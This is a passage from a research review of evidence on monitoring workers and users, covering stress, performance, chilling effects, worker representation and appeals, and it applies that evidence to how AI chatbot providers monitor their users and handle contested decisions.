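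*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 independent samples with 23,461 people in total. Electronic performance monitoring means using technology to observe, record and analyse information about how people do their jobs. The meta-analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress, whatever form it takes. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more transparently and less invasively.

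Transparency thus made people feel better about monitoring without removing the stress. But telling people about monitoring is different from giving them a say in it, so these results are weak evidence that consultation helps.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was practically zero (−0.01). Monitoring also correlated only weakly with stress (0.11), job satisfaction (−0.10) and counterproductive behaviour such as taking unauthorised breaks (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress, though monitoring could still be much more stressful in some workplaces than the average suggests.

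Studies disagree about whether monitoring improves performance. *The Invisible Eye?* reports two field studies in call centres, where more frequent monitoring went with better performance. In the first, calls were of higher quality when less time passed between an employee's assessments. This compares more and less frequent assessment of people who were all monitored, whereas the meta-analyses mostly measure the effect of monitoring itself. Regular feedback from a supervisor may improve performance even if a hidden camera doesn't. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the larger meta-analysis, also found no performance gains from monitoring that had no explicit purpose.

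In *Stripped of Agency*, Chase Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring can even lead people to break more rules. They surveyed employees and ran an experiment in which participants had a chance to cheat. They think monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because someone else is policing it. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated overall. Giving workers a say might therefore reduce rule-breaking if it makes them feel fairly treated, but the researchers didn't test this.

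AI monitoring seems to provoke more resistance than monitoring by people. In *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran four experiments with nearly 1,200 participants. In one, people brainstormed ideas while either an AI system or a research assistant supposedly watched them. More than 30 per cent criticised the AI surveillance, compared with about 7 per cent who criticised the human surveillance. In one of the experiments, people monitored by AI also came up with fewer ideas. People minded AI monitoring less when they expected it to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

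More recent research on AI at work has focused on managers. For the OECD report *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 28 per cent worried that it was unclear who would answer for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic. A worker who contests her score may therefore be asking a manager who doesn't understand it either. But a survey of managers can't show how often the scores are wrong, or whether consulting workers would improve them.

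A policing experiment tested the effect of voice more directly. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to use either the usual routine or a script in which officers explained the purpose of the test, treated drivers courteously and asked for their views. In a questionnaire, drivers who heard the script thought better of the police and said they were more willing to comply. However, only about 13 per cent of drivers returned the questionnaire, and the researchers didn't observe whether those drivers drank less before driving.

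Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach with road checks in Scotland, and drivers' satisfaction fell in the areas that adopted it, relative to areas that didn't. The officers may have applied the approach badly, but a chatbot provider could easily do the same. Both trials also combined voice with explanation and courtesy, so even the Queensland result can't be credited to voice alone.

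Online communities offer some better evidence on behaviour, but it concerns telling people the rules rather than giving them a say. In an experiment by Nathan Matias (2019) across 2,190 discussions in a Reddit science community, posting the rules at the top raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Those who had read the guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. This is only a correlation, and people who read guidelines may be more cooperative to begin with.

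These results weaken the claim that openness mainly helps people evade detection. But most newcomers to a science forum aren't trying to evade its moderators, so the results don't show what a stalker would do with the same information.

### Giving up lawful activities

Monitoring can also put innocent users off asking lawful questions, which leaves them with no decision to appeal against.

The best-known evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views had been rising before the revelations, then fell suddenly by roughly a fifth and kept declining. Reading about al-Qaeda is legal, so this suggests that people gave up lawful reading out of caution. Alex Marthews and Catherine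 Tucker found a similar effect on Google, where people made fewer searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

Both studies infer people's motives from changes in traffic. Interest in terrorism could have declined for other reasons, so the researchers compared these subjects with less sensitive ones. In Penney's 2017 survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, a majority said that government surveillance would make them less likely to discuss certain topics online. But answers to a hypothetical question may exaggerate what people would actually do.

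Monitoring might have a stronger effect on chatbot users than on encyclopaedia readers, because chatbot users reveal more about themselves, or a weaker one if they think of a conversation with software as private. Researchers could look for a change after August 2025, when OpenAI described its policy on police referrals, but no published study appears to have done so. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's cooperation because it holds the data. A tool that analyses conversations in aggregate, like Anthropic's Clio, could count how often users ask about lawful but sensitive subjects, though this would itself be monitoring.

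It is even less clear whether being able to contest monitoring makes people less cautious. An appeals process should reassure a novelist who mainly worries about losing her account by mistake, but it does nothing for a man who is embarrassed that a stranger might read about his divorce. A shorter retention period or a rule that fewer people can read conversations would help him more.

Contestability could also make some people more cautious, because people must know about monitoring to object to it, and the readers Penney studied changed their behaviour because they had learned of it. A provider that sends every user a detailed notice about its threat detection may help a few hundred people appeal but scare many more away from harmless questions. Providers still have good reason to disclose monitoring, since users who discover it later may lose trust in everything the provider says. But the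 risk of scaring users is a reason to explain clearly what the monitoring does not look for, and to check whether people who read the notice stop asking about lawful subjects.

### What worker representation changes

*Contested Transparency* (2023), by Gabriel Burdin, Stefano Dughera, Fabio Landini and Filippo Belloc, is the best quantitative study of worker representation and digital monitoring. It used data on more than 21,000 European workplaces and found that those with works councils or similar bodies were more likely to use monitoring technology, though one might expect such bodies to discourage employers from buying it.

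That could be because large firms tend to have both. So they also compared workplaces just below and just above the size at which employees gain a right to representation. These workplaces should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the threshold is more likely to be an effect of representation. The comparison still pointed to a positive effect.

Their explanation is that workers are less hostile to monitoring if they know their council can stop the employer from using it to punish them, so the employer can adopt it with less trouble.

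Employers' groups could cite these figures as evidence that co-determination doesn't have to block technology. Someone who thinks trackers are degrading on any terms could cite them as evidence that representation makes installing trackers more acceptable. The figures don't settle the matter, because they only count the workplaces that use monitoring and don't measure whether they use it well.

Case studies give more detail about what agreements contain. *Negotiating Limits on Algorithmic Management in Digitalised Services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares call centres in Germany and Norway. Worker representatives there used co-determination rights and data protection law to negotiate protections for workers' privacy and discretion over how they did their jobs. These institutions are strong and the firms were highly unionised, so a similar agreement would be harder to get in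 a workplace without a union.

*Collective Voice and Worker Well-Being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) linked union influence over performance monitoring in call centres to lower emotional exhaustion. This is encouraging because Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring raised stress regardless of its characteristics. A union might still affect what happens after the software records a poor score. However, the link could also arise because managers in calmer workplaces are more willing to listen to a union.

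None of this research compares the error rates of monitoring systems with and without worker representation. The warehouse example plausibly explains how consultation could improve accuracy, but researchers would need records of mistakes before and after consultation to show how often it does.

### The effect on safety

Researchers have often measured perceived fairness. They have also measured stress and job performance under monitoring and, less often, compliance and caution about lawful activity, but they have rarely isolated the effect of having a say on these outcomes. They have almost never measured whether having a say makes AI monitoring more accurate or prevents more harm.

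*AppealMod* is probably the closest thing to a field test of an appeals process. Its developers ran a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community with more than 29 million users, where volunteer moderators handle appeals against bans. Banned users in the test group had to answer extra questions before a moderator would see their appeal, and many dropped out. Moderators saw only 30 per cent of the initial appeals and less than 10 per cent of the abusive ones, but they granted roughly as many appeals as in the control group.

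The experiment suggests that a provider can discard many hopeless appeals with little effort, which may ease the worry that appeals will overwhelm reviewers. But extra questions conflict with Abiri's call for "low-friction filing" and may discourage second-language writers or people in distress whose bans were mistaken. Similar totals don't prove that the same kinds of people got their accounts back. The experiment also didn't test whether the moderators' decisions were correct, or whether the people they readmitted went on to behave well.

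No published study appears to measure how giving users a say affects the safety performance of AI monitoring, such as how many real threats it catches, how many innocent people it flags or how many attacks follow. Claims that contestation makes monitoring safer or more dangerous therefore rest on arguments, individual cases and evidence from neighbouring fields.

A provider could test part of this by randomly assigning flagged accounts that pose no imminent danger either to its normal procedure or to one in which users explain themselves before a reviewer decides. Independent auditors would then judge a sample from each group without knowing which procedure the provider had used. If the normal procedure closes 10 per cent of these accounts by mistake and the new one 8 per cent, the provider would need about 3,200 accounts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference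 at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Violence is much rarer, so a test of harm is far more difficult. If one flagged user in 10,000 went on to attack someone under the normal procedure, and the new procedure halved that rate, the same calculation would require about 470,000 users in each group. The total of 940,000 is more than twice the number of people who appealed to Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The provider would also have to learn of attacks by people whose accounts it had closed, and it might not unless the police or a newspaper connected the attacker with a chatbot.
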